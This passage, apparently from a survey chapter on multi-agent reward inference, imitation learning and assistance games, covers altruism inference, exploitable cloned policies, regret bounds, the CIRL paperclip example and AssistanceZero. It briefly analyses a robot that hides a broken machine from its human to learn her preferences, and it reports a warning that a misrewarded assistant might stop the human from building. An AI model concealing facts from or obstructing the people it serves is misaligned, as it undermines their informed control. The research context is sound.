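Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) simplified the problem by splitting it into several single-agent ones, as Freihaut and Ramponi recount. When the other agents' policies stay fixed, each agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so the observer can apply any single-agent method to each agent in turn.

In the two-robot example, suppose the first robot's partner always takes the detour. A single-agent method that treats the partner as part of the environment, and looks for a reward that depends only on the robot's own action, infers that the detour is worth 1 more than the corridor. This reward explains the behaviour perfectly, but if a new partner always takes the corridor, a machine that follows it still takes the detour and earns 2 instead of the 4 it could have earned in the corridor. The inferred reward leads to the right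 choice only with partners who enter the corridor less than a third of the time.

The shortcut is safer if an agent's true reward depends only on the state and its own action. The other agents then influence only the transitions, which the observer can recalculate for a new partner. But the usual shaping ambiguity remains, and a shaping term that was harmless with the old partner can change behaviour with the new one. Fu and colleagues noted the limits of learning from a single Nash equilibrium.

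Other early methods modelled the interaction explicitly but looked for one plausible reward function instead of describing the whole feasible set. The best known is multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Yu, Song and Ermon in 2019. It trains a classifier to distinguish experts from learning agents, while the agents try to imitate the experts so closely that the classifier cannot tell them apart. The reward estimate comes from the classifier. The method assumes a type of equilibrium in which agents respond to one another with some randomness, as in quantal response. It can reproduce expert behaviour well, but this does not guarantee it has found the true rewards.

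### Separating altruism from self-interest

People often care about what happens to others, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret. A cook who clears the counter for a colleague may want to help, or may simply like a tidy counter. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model this by giving each agent i an intrinsic reward rᵢ and an altruism level ρᵢ. The agent acts to maximise

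rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + ρᵢ × (the average of the other agents' intrinsic rewards).

An agent with ρ = 0 is selfish, one with ρ = 1 values the others' average reward as much as its own, and one with ρ = −1 wants to lower that average as much as it wants to raise its own reward. The game is zero-sum if every agent has ρ = −1 and fully cooperative if all n agents have ρ = n − 1.

This reward is additively separable, so altruism has no effect on behaviour in a one-shot game, where an agent's action cannot change what the others earn. Altruism affects behaviour only when an agent's action leads to states that are better or worse for the others.

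If the observer sees only one group of agents, their intrinsic rewards remain ambiguous up to potential shaping, even if their altruism levels are known. Villin and Dimitrakakis resolve this by observing the same agents in different groups. For example, a cook who likes a tidy counter will clear it for everyone, while an altruistic cook will clear it only for colleagues who need the space. A higher altruism level ρᵢ adds a multiple of the partners' intrinsic rewards to agent i's reward. Because this addition changes with the partners, no single change to agent i's own intrinsic reward can reproduce it in every group.

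Their main theorem covers agents who play a quantal response equilibrium in every group. If each agent appears in two groups that produce sufficiently different transitions, the observer can identify all altruism levels exactly and all intrinsic rewards up to a constant. The condition on the transitions is again that a matrix has rank 2S − 1. The theorem also requires that partners' intrinsic rewards vary from state to state, because altruism towards a partner with a constant reward would not affect behaviour. One additional agent is enough to form suitable groups. For example, three cooks can form three pairs, with each cook in two of them.

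The theorem makes the simplifying assumptions that the agents know one another's intrinsic rewards, that each agent is equally altruistic towards everyone, and that the observer knows how random the agents' choices are.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested two Bayesian methods that do not need this last piece of information. The direct method evaluates how likely the observed actions would be in a quantal response equilibrium under each possible combination of rewards. The policy-based method first estimates the agents' policies and then favours rewards under which these policies are nearly optimal. It measures this with either the stability gap, which compares each agent's policy with its quantal response to the others' current policies, or the best-response gap, which is a version of the Nash gap.

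The experiments used random games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Four agents were available, so there were four possible groups of three. Each method received a total of 200 runs of 1,000 steps, from either one group or all four. The table shows the errors in the inferred altruism levels, on a scale where random guessing has an error of 1. MAMQL is a recent method based on Q-learning.

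| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-based, stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-based, best-response gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | not tested | 0.855 |
| Multi-agent adversarial | not tested | 3.313 |

Varied groups reduced the error of the policy-based method with the stability gap by a factor of almost 15. The direct method did nearly as well with one group as with four, although in theory one group leaves the rewards ambiguous. Its assumptions about which rewards are plausible may have resolved this ambiguity, and the simulated agents' behaviour matched its other assumptions exactly. The direct method was much less reliable in a second set of games with four players. The two older methods were given the randomness of the agents' choices but could not combine data from several groups, so the comparison also reflects this difference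 in data.

A second experiment tested whether the inferred rewards were useful when behaviour changed. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs in a small kitchen with 3,420 states. One liked delivering dishes, one liked cooking them and one liked both. All were selfish or slightly hostile, with ρ between −0.25 and 0. After inferring their rewards, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with a machine whose altruism they could set between −8 and 8, and measured how well the remaining chef did.

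With data from all three pairs, the policy-based method performed almost as well as a machine given the true rewards. The error in the remaining chef's outcome was 0.025, compared with 0.330 when all the data came from one pair and 0.450 for MAMQL. With MAMQL's rewards, making the machine more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because the machine was optimizing for preferences the chef did not have. The chefs were simulated and satisfied the model's assumptions, so the experiment does not show how well the method would separate altruism from self-interest in people, who may treat a friend and a rival very differently.

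## Why copying experts can leave agents exploitable

An observer who cannot tell which rewards explain a behaviour can instead copy the behaviour, which is called imitation learning. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the learner counts how often the experts took each action in each state and then chooses actions with the same frequencies. With enough recordings of a lone expert, the copy earns almost as much as the expert. Copies of several experts can also earn as much as the originals, but some agent may still be able to earn more by deviating. Recordings in which nobody deviates don't show how the experts would have responded to a deviation.

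### A guard and an intruder

A two-step zero-sum game between an intruder and a guard shows the problem. The intruder first decides whether to break into a building. If the intruder stays out, both get 0. If the intruder breaks in, they go to either the vault or the office while the guard searches one of the two, and neither sees the other's choice. The table gives the guard's reward, and the intruder's reward is the negative of it.

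| | Intruder in the vault | Intruder in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Guard searches the vault | 3 | −1 |
| Guard searches the office | −5 | 3 |

If the guard searches the vault with probability g, the intruder expects 5 − 8g from the vault and 4g − 3 from the office. An expert guard chooses g = 2/3, which makes both payoffs −1/3, so an expert intruder stays out. These policies form a Nash equilibrium.

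Recordings of these experts contain no break-ins. A learner that copies both players reproduces the first step perfectly but has no data on the second step, so the copied guard's response to a break-in is arbitrary.

| Copied guard's g | Intruder's best plan | Intruder's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3, as the expert | Stay out | 0 |
| 1/2 | Break in, go to the vault | 1 |
| 1 | Break in, go to the office | 1 |
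| 0 | Break in, go to the vault | 5 |

All four guards earn the same as the expert as long as the intruder stays out, but their Nash gaps range from 0 to 5. Breaking in is unprofitable only if g lies between 5/8 and 3/4, so a guard with a uniformly random g would be safe one time in eight. Behavioural cloning commonly picks actions uniformly at random in unseen states, which gives g = 1/2 and a Nash gap of 1. Inferring rewards from the same recordings would not help, because the feasible reward set barely restricts the payoffs after a break-in.

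### The value gap and the regret gap

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, distinguish two goals for a copy. They consider a mediator, such as a navigation app, that recommends actions to several agents and learns from recordings of an expert mediator. Let πᴱ be the expert joint policy and π the learned one. The value gap compares what the agents earn if they all follow the recommendations:

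value gap = max over i of [ Vᵢ(πᴱ) − Vᵢ(π) ].

The regret R(π) is the most that any agent could gain by departing from its recommendations while the others follow theirs, and

regret gap = R(π) − R(πᴱ).

When the agents randomise independently, R is the Nash gap. If the experts are also at an equilibrium, their R is 0, so the regret gap equals the copy's Nash gap.

For a lone agent, the gap in regret between the copy and the expert equals the gap in value. If V* is the best achievable value, the copy's regret is V* − V(π) and the expert's is V* − V(πᴱ), so their difference is V(πᴱ) − V(π). A lone agent that behaves like the expert never enters states missing from the expert's demonstrations, but in a game, another agent can steer it into them.

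To locate the problem, Tang and colleagues split an agent's gain from a deviation φ into three parts:

Vᵢ(π, φ) − Vᵢ(π) = [Vᵢ(π, φ) − Vᵢ(πᴱ, φ)] + [Vᵢ(πᴱ, φ) − Vᵢ(πᴱ)] + [Vᵢ(πᴱ) − Vᵢ(π)].

Here Vᵢ(π, φ) is agent i's value if it deviates while the others follow π. For an intruder who heads for the vault against the guard with g = 1/2, the equation becomes 1 = 4/3 − 1/3 + 0. The −1/3 is what the intruder would have lost against the expert, and the 0 is the value gap. The 4/3 comes from how the copy and the expert differ after a break-in, which the recordings don't cover.

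This loss can grow with the length of the game. Tang and colleagues constructed a game of H steps in which a copy visits each state and takes each action there as often as the experts do, yet has a regret gap of H − 2. The agents in this game share one reward, so a deviation that benefits one agent benefits both. A large regret gap therefore means that a policy is unstable, but the instability is harmful only if the agents' interests conflict.

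A regret gap of zero does not guarantee a value gap of zero either. Without their cost limit, the two robots are at an equilibrium if both always take the detour, and also if both always take the corridor. If the experts take the corridor and the learners take the detour, the regret gap is 0 but the value gap is 1. Tang and colleagues proved that the value gap must also be zero if the regret gap is zero for every possible reward function and the agents may deviate in any way.

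### Recordings that cover deviations

One way to close the regret gap is to record experts who visit every state. Suppose they spend at least a fraction β of their time in each state, and the copy's average error in those recordings is ε. All of the error could be in the rarest state, so with ε = 0.001 and β = 0.01, the copy could be wrong there 10% of the time. A deviating agent could lead the others to that state in every run. The bound for behavioural cloning is therefore of order εuH/β, where u bounds how much a one-step deviation from the experts' policy can change an agent's value. Tang and colleagues show that behavioural cloning cannot avoid the factor 1/β.

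Their algorithm MALICE removes the factor by giving more weight to errors in states that a deviation would make more frequent. It still needs recordings from every state. A second algorithm, BLADES, works without such coverage but must be able to ask the expert what to do in the states that deviations lead to. Both algorithms go through every possible deviation, and with just ten states and two actions, each agent has 2²⁰ of them, or about a million.

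Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, calculated how many recordings behavioural cloning needs in two-player zero-sum games. Their bound on the Nash gap is proportional to C/√N, where N is the number of recordings. C measures how much more often play reaches a state when a player best-responds to the copy than when the experts play each other, in the worst case over all states.

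If intruders had broken in by mistake in 1% of the recorded runs, C would be roughly 100. Ten thousand recordings would then include about 100 break-ins, and an estimate of g = 2/3 based on them would typically be off by about 0.05. An error of this size in the wrong direction would let the intruder gain 0.07. If there were no break-ins, C would be infinite and more recordings would not help.

A learner can remain exploitable even if it knows where each action leads. This knowledge sometimes lets it steer back to familiar states, but Freihaut and colleagues constructed a game in which that is impossible. Every algorithm that relies only on recordings has an expected Nash gap of at least 1/(1 − γ) in some game of this kind.

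The recordings must cover not only the states that a best response to the *experts* could reach, but also states that become attractive only because the copy responds badly there. The guard's recordings meet the first condition, because breaking in is a mistake against the expert guard. In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) used a three-state game with the same structure to prove that the first condition is not enough. Without further coverage, the expected Nash gap can be at least (H − 1)/60, however much data the learner has.

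### Asking the expert during learning

If the expert is available for questions, the learner can find its own weak points. MAIL-BRO, an algorithm from *Learning Equilibria from Data*, uses an oracle that returns a best response to any policy. It repeats three steps for each player:

1. The oracle finds an opponent policy that does the most damage to the current copy.
2. The learner plays the copy against this opponent and selects one of the states they visit.
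3. It asks the expert for an action in that state and makes this action more likely.

In the guard game, the oracle returns a break-in as soon as one is profitable, and the expert's answers then show the guard's missing response. But access to the oracle is a strong assumption, because a best response depends on rewards the learner does not know.

MURMAIL, from the same paper, replaces the oracle with an opponent that learns to reach the states where the copy and the expert differ most. It needs no rewards but must ask the expert many more questions. MAIL-WARM, which Freihaut and colleagues introduced in the later paper, separates exploration from imitation. For every state and step, it first learns how one player can reach that state at that step while the other follows the expert's policy. It then collects the expert's actions along these routes.

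| Method | What it needs | Expert data for a Nash gap of ε | At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Recordings with finite C | Order C²/ε² | 100 × C² |
| MAIL-BRO | Expert and best-response oracle | Order 1/ε⁴ | 10,000 |
| MURMAIL | Expert | Order 1/ε⁸ | 100,000,000 |
| MAIL-WARM | Expert | Order 1/ε² | 100 |

MAIL-BRO also needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ calls to its oracle. No method can improve on 1/ε² in general, even with access to the expert.

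The constants matter in practice because they grow quickly with the size of the game. With ten states, ten steps and two actions per player, the bound for MAIL-WARM is lower than that for behavioural cloning only if C exceeds about 630. Freihaut and colleagues found the same trade-off for MURMAIL in experiments on the game from their impossibility proof. Behavioural cloning failed when C was infinite but could be more efficient than MURMAIL when C was finite.

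All these results treat each state separately, so experience in one does not help in another. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) instead describes states and actions by features. A guard who has seen break-ins on the ground floor may know how to respond on the first floor. The coefficient C now compares features instead of individual states, so it can be finite even if the experts never visit some states. The features must still distinguish situations that call for different responses. If all states had the same features, C would take its lowest value, 1, but the copy could not represent the expert's policy in most games. Viano and colleagues also developed an interactive method based on neural networks, which clearly outperformed behavioural cloning on Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4.

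### When a copy is hard to exploit

*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) examines what a learner can conclude from the copying error alone. If the experts visit every state and the copy matches how often they take each joint action in each state, the copy is the same equilibrium. Matching only how often they visit each state is not enough. In one example, two cooperating experts choose the same action and earn an average of 2/3 per step. A copy in which the agents choose different actions visits each state as often as the experts do but earns −1.

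With small errors, even assessing the copy is difficult. Bergerault and colleagues considered the lowest Nash gap that any copy with a given error could have. Computing this number is PPAD-hard, even for two-player matrix games with known payoffs. The result does not rule out useful upper bounds, and they derived one for experts with dominant strategies, which are best whatever the other agents do. If n agents copy such experts with error ε, the Nash gap is at most

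2nε/(1 − γ)².

For two agents with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, this is 0.4, on a scale where the gap could be as large as 20.

Most experts do not have dominant strategies. For these cases, Bergerault and colleagues add a term δ(ε) to 2nε in the numerator. δ(ε) measures how far an agent's best response can move from the expert's policy when the other agents' policies change by up to ε.

The robot example shows how much this depends on the equilibrium. Suppose again that there is no cost limit, and that each copied robot enters the corridor 5 percentage points more often than the expert, so ε = 0.1.

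| Expert equilibrium (p, q) | δ(ε) | Bound on the Nash gap | Actual Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 1.33 | 1.73 | 0.09 |

At (0, 0), the detour remains the best response despite the error. At (1/3, 1/3), the slightest error makes one action strictly better, so the best response jumps to that action. But the robots are almost indifferent between the actions there, so they gain little by switching. A large δ therefore suggests that the copy may be exploitable but doesn't prove it. Entropy regularisation makes best responses change more gradually, and Bergerault and colleagues expect it to keep δ small.

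The Nash gap also assumes that the other agents do not react when one agent deviates. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who adapts to it. To choose a good policy, the leader has to predict how the follower would respond to policies the leader has not yet tried. The paper proves that observing the follower's response to one fixed policy can be insufficient for this, even with unlimited data.

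The follower's responses to further policies can supply the missing information, as with the robots and their different partners in the previous section. Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm therefore chooses policies that make those responses informative. After K interactions, the leader's shortfall is at most of order d/√K, where d is the number of features that describe the follower's reward. This guarantee covers repeated games with a single state.

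### Learning to navigate among other agents

Another approach is to copy each agent's individual habits and use a game to model how the agents respond to one another. Sun and Murphey (2025), in *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games*, tested this on five simulated agents who had to reach separate goals without colliding. Their method has two stages:

1. A neural network learns the agents' individual habits. It trains on recordings of the whole group, but treats each agent's states and actions as a separate example, without information about the others.
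2. A second network learns an interaction cost, such as the cost of coming too close. Each agent minimises this cost plus a penalty for departing from its individual habits. Training adjusts the cost until the Nash equilibrium of the resulting game reproduces the recorded actions.

*Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models* (2025) describes the underlying method in full. The method represents policies as probability distributions over paths, so it does not require agents to be perfectly rational.

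Sun and Murphey trained the system on 50 recorded trials, then had it control one of the agents in 100 new trials. It kept farther from the other agents than a policy based only on individual habits did, and it navigated no less efficiently. In both respects, it performed about as well as the program that generated the recordings. Sun and Murphey call these results preliminary.

The robot can respond to situations missing from the recordings by computing a new equilibrium of the learned game. This response is only as good as the learned cost, which the recordings may not determine in those situations. In the tests, the other four agents assumed that the robot would behave like the recorded agents, and none tried to exploit it. The experiment therefore measured how well the robot imitated cooperative behaviour, but not its Nash gap.

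## Inferring rewards from learners and from partners

The reward inference methods described so far assume that the observed agents have settled on their policies and that the observer takes no part in the game. Neither assumption holds for a robot that works beside its owner and infers what she wants while she is still finding that out herself. Agents who are still learning make mistakes, but how they correct them can reveal rewards that a finished policy leaves ambiguous. When the observer takes part in the game, the other agent has a reason to reveal its reward or to hide it.

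### Bounding payoffs by regret

An agent's regret is the extra reward it would have received by playing the best single action in every round, if the other agents' moves had stayed the same. Many learning algorithms drive the average regret per round towards zero, even if the agents never reach an equilibrium. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, used this property to infer how much advertisers value a click.

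In the auctions they studied, advertisers bid for positions next to search results and pay only when someone clicks. An observer who knows the rules and all the bids can calculate what a different bid would have achieved. Let ΔP be the number of additional clicks that a fixed bid b′ would have brought per round, and ΔC the additional cost. If an advertiser values a click at v and has an average regret of at most ε, then

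v ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε for every bid b′.

Comparing an advertiser's bids with a higher fixed bid gives an upper bound on v, the advertiser's value per click, and comparing them with a lower fixed bid gives a lower bound. Suppose the advertiser's changing bids brought 100 clicks a day for $100. A fixed higher bid would have brought 120 clicks for $140, and a fixed lower one 80 clicks for $70. If the advertiser has no regret, the 20 extra clicks were worth at most the $40 they would have cost, and the 20 clicks lost with the lower bid were worth at least the $30 it would have saved, so v is between $1.50 and $2. If the regret could be as high as $10 a day, v is between $1 and $2.50.

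Sometimes no value is consistent with zero regret. If the lower bid would have cost only $50, zero regret would require v to be at least $2.50 and at most $2. The smallest regret consistent with any value is then $5, at v = $2.25.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to nine advertising accounts on the search engine Bing over one week. All nine changed their bids often, some several times an hour. For each listing, the researchers chose the value that minimized regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. This share was practically zero for about 30% of the listings in an account and spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40% for the rest. The equilibrium assumption would therefore have suited fewer than a third of the listings. Advertisers bid about 60% of their inferred value on average, but the data cannot confirm this figure, because only the advertisers know their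 true values.

Dropping the equilibrium assumption reduces precision only slightly. With N sampled auctions, the error in the estimated set of values and regrets is of order (log N / N)^(1/3) under mild conditions, compared with N^(−1/3) for an earlier method that assumed equilibrium. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes regret-based inference as relaxing the classical approach, because low-regret bidders need only approximate a coarse correlated equilibrium, and Nash equilibrium is a special case of this.

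The bounds are informative because the auction rules leave only one number unknown for each advertiser. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a single learner whose reward function can be anything. An observer who knows only that the learner has low regret can identify good actions by copying the learner's latest choice. In a game with one state, the observer's total regret then exceeds the learner's by at most 1. But no method can guarantee accurate estimates of the rewards themselves, because a learner who soon settles on the better of two actions may behave the same way whether the other is slightly or much worse.

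The observer can learn more if the learner's estimates of the rewards converge and its choices approach a quantal response. The observer can then infer the differences between rewards from the choice frequencies, as with settled agents, if it knows how random the choices are.

### Reading rewards from policy updates

A learner's policy updates contain further information. Jacq and colleagues posed this problem in 2019 under the name "learning from a learner". They assumed that each new policy is a randomised response to the action values under the old one:

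τ log( π_new(a) / π_new(a′) ) = Q_old(a) − Q_old(a′).

Here τ again measures randomness, and Q_old(a) is the value of taking action a once and then following the old policy. An observer who sees both policies can therefore infer the differences in value that led to the change. If τ = 0.5 and the learner now chooses a three times as often as a′, Q_old(a) must be 0.55 higher than Q_old(a′).

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, instead assumed that the learner takes gradient steps, which need not improve the policy every time. Let zₜ be the parameters of the learner's policy after t updates and αₜ its learning rate. The reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights ω, and the matrix Gₜ contains the gradient of each feature's expected total. Each update then satisfies

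zₜ₊₁ − zₜ = αₜ Gₜ ω.

If the observer knows everything except ω, least squares gives the weights directly. A single update is enough if no two sets of weights would produce the same step. In practice, the observer sees only states and actions, so the algorithm, LOGEL, has to estimate the rest:

1. It estimates each policy in the sequence by behavioural cloning.
2. It estimates the gradients Gₜ from the recorded runs.
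3. It alternates between finding the best weights for the current learning rates and the best learning rates for the current weights.

The method recovers the weights only up to scale, because doubling the weights and halving the learning rates would produce the same updates. Its error bound falls with the square root of the number of runs recorded for each policy. Observing more updates helps less, because it does not remove the bias caused by inaccurate gradients. This bias made no visible difference in the experiments, however.

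In a small grid world, LOGEL recovered the rewards of four kinds of learner, including some that did not use gradient steps. Jacq and colleagues' method failed with the policy-gradient learner and needed more updates for two of the others. Ramponi and colleagues also tested both methods on a simulated arm and a simulated hopping robot. They used only the last 10 of 20 updates because the first 10 were too noisy. Agents trained on LOGEL's rewards did well in both tasks, though they learned slowly in the arm task. Jacq and colleagues' method failed in the hopping task, but it had to fit a neural network, while LOGEL started from a few suitable features.

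### When several learners update at once

When several agents learn at once, the gradient Gₜ also depends on the other agents' current policies. An observer who ignores this can find the updates contradictory. Suppose the two robots have no cost limit and take gradient steps of size 0.1, starting with corridor probabilities of p = 0.5 and q = 0.2. The first robot's gradient is 3q − 1 and the second's is 3p − 1.

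| Step | p before | q before | Change in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.200 | −0.040 |
| 2 | 0.460 | 0.250 | −0.025 |
| 3 | 0.435 | 0.288 | −0.014 |
| 4 | 0.421 | 0.319 | −0.004 |
| 5 | 0.417 | 0.345 | +0.003 |

An observer who looks for a reward that depends only on the first robot's own action would conclude from the first step that the corridor is worth 0.4 less than the detour. The fifth step would suggest that it is worth slightly more. The robot's reward function has not changed, but its partner now enters the corridor more than a third of the time.

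An observer who tracks both robots can use this change. Let x be the advantage of the corridor over the detour if the partner is in the corridor, and y the advantage if the partner takes the detour. The first two steps give

0.20x + 0.80y = −0.40

0.25x + 0.75y = −0.25,

so x = 2 and y = −1, which are the true values. A pair that had already settled on the detour would never have revealed x. The partner's learning here supplies the variation that an observer of settled agents has to create by changing partners.

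However, the two equations are almost the same, so an error of 0.001 in one of the measured changes shifts the estimate of x − y by 0.2. The observer also needs to know how the agents learn. If they anticipate each other's updates, as in opponent shaping, every step contains a second term that an observer using LOGEL would mistake for part of the reward.

Regret-based bounds are less sensitive to simultaneous learning, because they compare an agent's actions with the alternatives given what the other agents actually did. Ramponi and colleagues give multi-agent environments as a motivation for their method, but their guarantees cover a single learner in an environment with fixed rules, as do those of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

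### Assistance games and teaching

An observer who takes part can help the agent it observes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this situation as a Markov game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, but the robot initially knows only how likely each value is. Both see the state and each other's actions.

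The robot's objective is to maximise the human's reward, not to adopt her preferences as its own. If it infers that she wants coffee, it should bring her some rather than drink it itself. Because they share a reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, although neither teaching nor learning is an explicit goal.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human acts as if she were alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show that acting this way is often not her best choice. She values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

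Suppose all values of θ are equally likely. If the human acts as if alone, she makes two paperclips when θ is above 1/2 and two staples when it is below. The robot's best response is to make 90 of the item she chose. After two paperclips, for example, θ averages 3/4, so 90 paperclips are worth 67.5 on average, while 50 of each item are worth 50. She would make one of each only if θ were exactly 1/2, and the robot would then do best to make 50 of each.

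A human who knows how the robot will respond should behave differently. If θ = 0.49, she slightly prefers staples:

| She makes | Worth | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own move and gains 4.10 from the robot's. For any θ, two paperclips give a total of 92θ, two staples give 92(1 − θ) and one of each gives 51. One of each is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. The robot's responses remain optimal when she teaches this way, so the two policies form an equilibrium.

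Teaching changes her action for about 11% of the possible values of θ, and for those values it raises the total by up to 5. Averaged over all values, it raises the total only from 69.00 to 69.27.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared demonstrations in a navigation task. An expert who simply maximised her own reward went to the best location, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. An instructive demonstration passed through both areas of high reward and gave the robot a better estimate. Designers of such systems should therefore expect people to depart from expert behaviour in order to communicate.

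### Misread and withheld information

Teaching helps only if the robot recognises it, and a robot that expects a teacher can misread someone who is not teaching. Suppose θ is 0.51 with probability 95% and 1 with probability 5%. A human who acts as if alone makes two paperclips in both cases. A teacher makes one of each if θ is 0.51, so that making two paperclips signals a strong preference. The table shows the average total for each combination of human and robot.

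| | Robot expects no teaching | Robot expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Human acts as if alone | 51.07 | 49.17 |
| Human teaches | 51.05 | 53.05 |

If the robot expects teaching when there is none, the pair earns 1.90 less, because the robot almost always makes 90 paperclips for someone who would prefer 50 of each. If the person teaches but the robot doesn't expect it, the pair earns 2.00 less than with the best combination, but only slightly less than it earns without any teaching.

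Milli and Dragan proved in 2019 that the literal interpretation is more robust in any game with a shared reward. If the human acts as if alone, a robot that assumes this is already playing a best response, so expecting her to teach cannot improve the result. If she instead adapts to a robot that interprets her actions literally, she does at least as well as she would by ignoring the robot. The second case requires her to know how the robot interprets her actions, which the teacher in the table does not.

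When the human cannot see the whole state, the robot may gain by hiding information from her. Suppose that θ is either 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, and that her paperclip machine is broken. If the robot tells her, she makes two staples whatever her preference, so the robot learns nothing about θ and makes 50 of each item, for an average total reward of 51.0. If the robot doesn't tell her, she goes to the machine for the item she prefers. She wastes her turn if that item is paperclips, but the robot learns θ and makes 90 of the item she prefers, for an average total reward of 72.8.

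The robot hides the fault to learn what she wants, and she benefits. This incentive disappears if she can state her preference directly, because the total is then 73.0 when she knows about the fault. It would also disappear if she taught the robot by going to the broken machine anyway.

### Solving larger assistance games

The best pair of policies is hard to compute because the human's action depends on a preference the robot cannot see. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the problem to one for a single coordinator, who chooses the robot's action and a rule that assigns the human an action for each value of θ. With three actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such rules. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential growth by exploiting the human's full information.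 Given the robot's plan, they could find the human's best action separately for each θ, which takes 30 evaluations in this example. Their Bellman update also works for models of imperfectly rational people. In larger problems that it made solvable, the human taught the robot, and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

These methods compute policies for a known game. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), designing learning algorithms that provably reach optimal play was still an open problem. Finding the best equilibrium is intractable in general, even when the players share a reward. The paper proposes learning dynamics for a subclass called communication games, in which one player's policy changes more steadily than the other's.

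Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, gave up such guarantees and tested a much larger game. A human builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, following a plan that the assistant cannot see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier experiments. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect change.

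PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, hardly learned to help. Most early attempts to place a block were wrong, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. Its neural network has four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- an estimate of the future reward;
- a prediction of which block belongs at each location;
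- a prediction of the human's next action.

A tree search uses the two predictions to simulate what would happen after different actions, as the program AlphaZero does for Go and chess, where the rules and the goal are known. The network then learns from the search results. The table shows averages over 1,000 houses with a simulated human.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Built by the assistant |
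|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best version of PPO rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

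Training the assistant also required a realistic model of the human. Models that planned for maximum reward built much faster than people and predicted human actions poorly. Models that imitated five recorded players predicted human actions well but built too slowly. A combination of imitation and tree search predicted them almost as well as imitation alone and built at a speed similar to people's, so the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

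In a study with real players, the AssistanceZero assistant received an average helpfulness rating of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. Players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When the assistant built several walls too high and the player removed one block, it lowered the others as well. However, the assistant learns a best response to a fixed model of people, so its training does not cover players who change how they build once they understand how it interprets their actions.

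### Partners with goals of their own

A driver and a pedestrian at a crossing want to avoid a collision, but each also has somewhere to go. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, developed a method for such partly aligned interests. A learner receives its own reward and must infer the reward of an expert while playing with it. The method works on two levels:

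1. At the lower level, the learner plays with the expert and adjusts its estimate of the expert's reward so that the resulting game makes the observed behaviour as likely as possible.
2. At the upper level, it adjusts a model of its own reward so that the policies for the resulting game earn it more of the reward it actually receives.

The second step must also account for how changing the learner's behaviour would alter what it infers about the expert. Mao and colleagues estimate this effect by shifting all parameters slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and comparing the results. After K rounds, the average squared gradient is at most of order 1/√K. The method therefore approaches a point where small changes bring little improvement, but this bound does not show that it finds the true reward or the best policy.

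The inferred rewards were evaluated by training policies for both sides on them and measuring the policies' performance with the true rewards. The table shows the learner's result in two of the four environments. In the particle game, the learner controls two agents that try to keep an adversary from finding a target.

| Method | Particle game | Navigation near a person |
|---|---|---|
| Both true rewards known | 5.03 | −20.22 |
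| Bi-level method | 4.84 | −21.09 |
| Assumes a shared reward | 7.59 | −54.20 |
| Ignores mutual influence | 13.09 | −101.45 |

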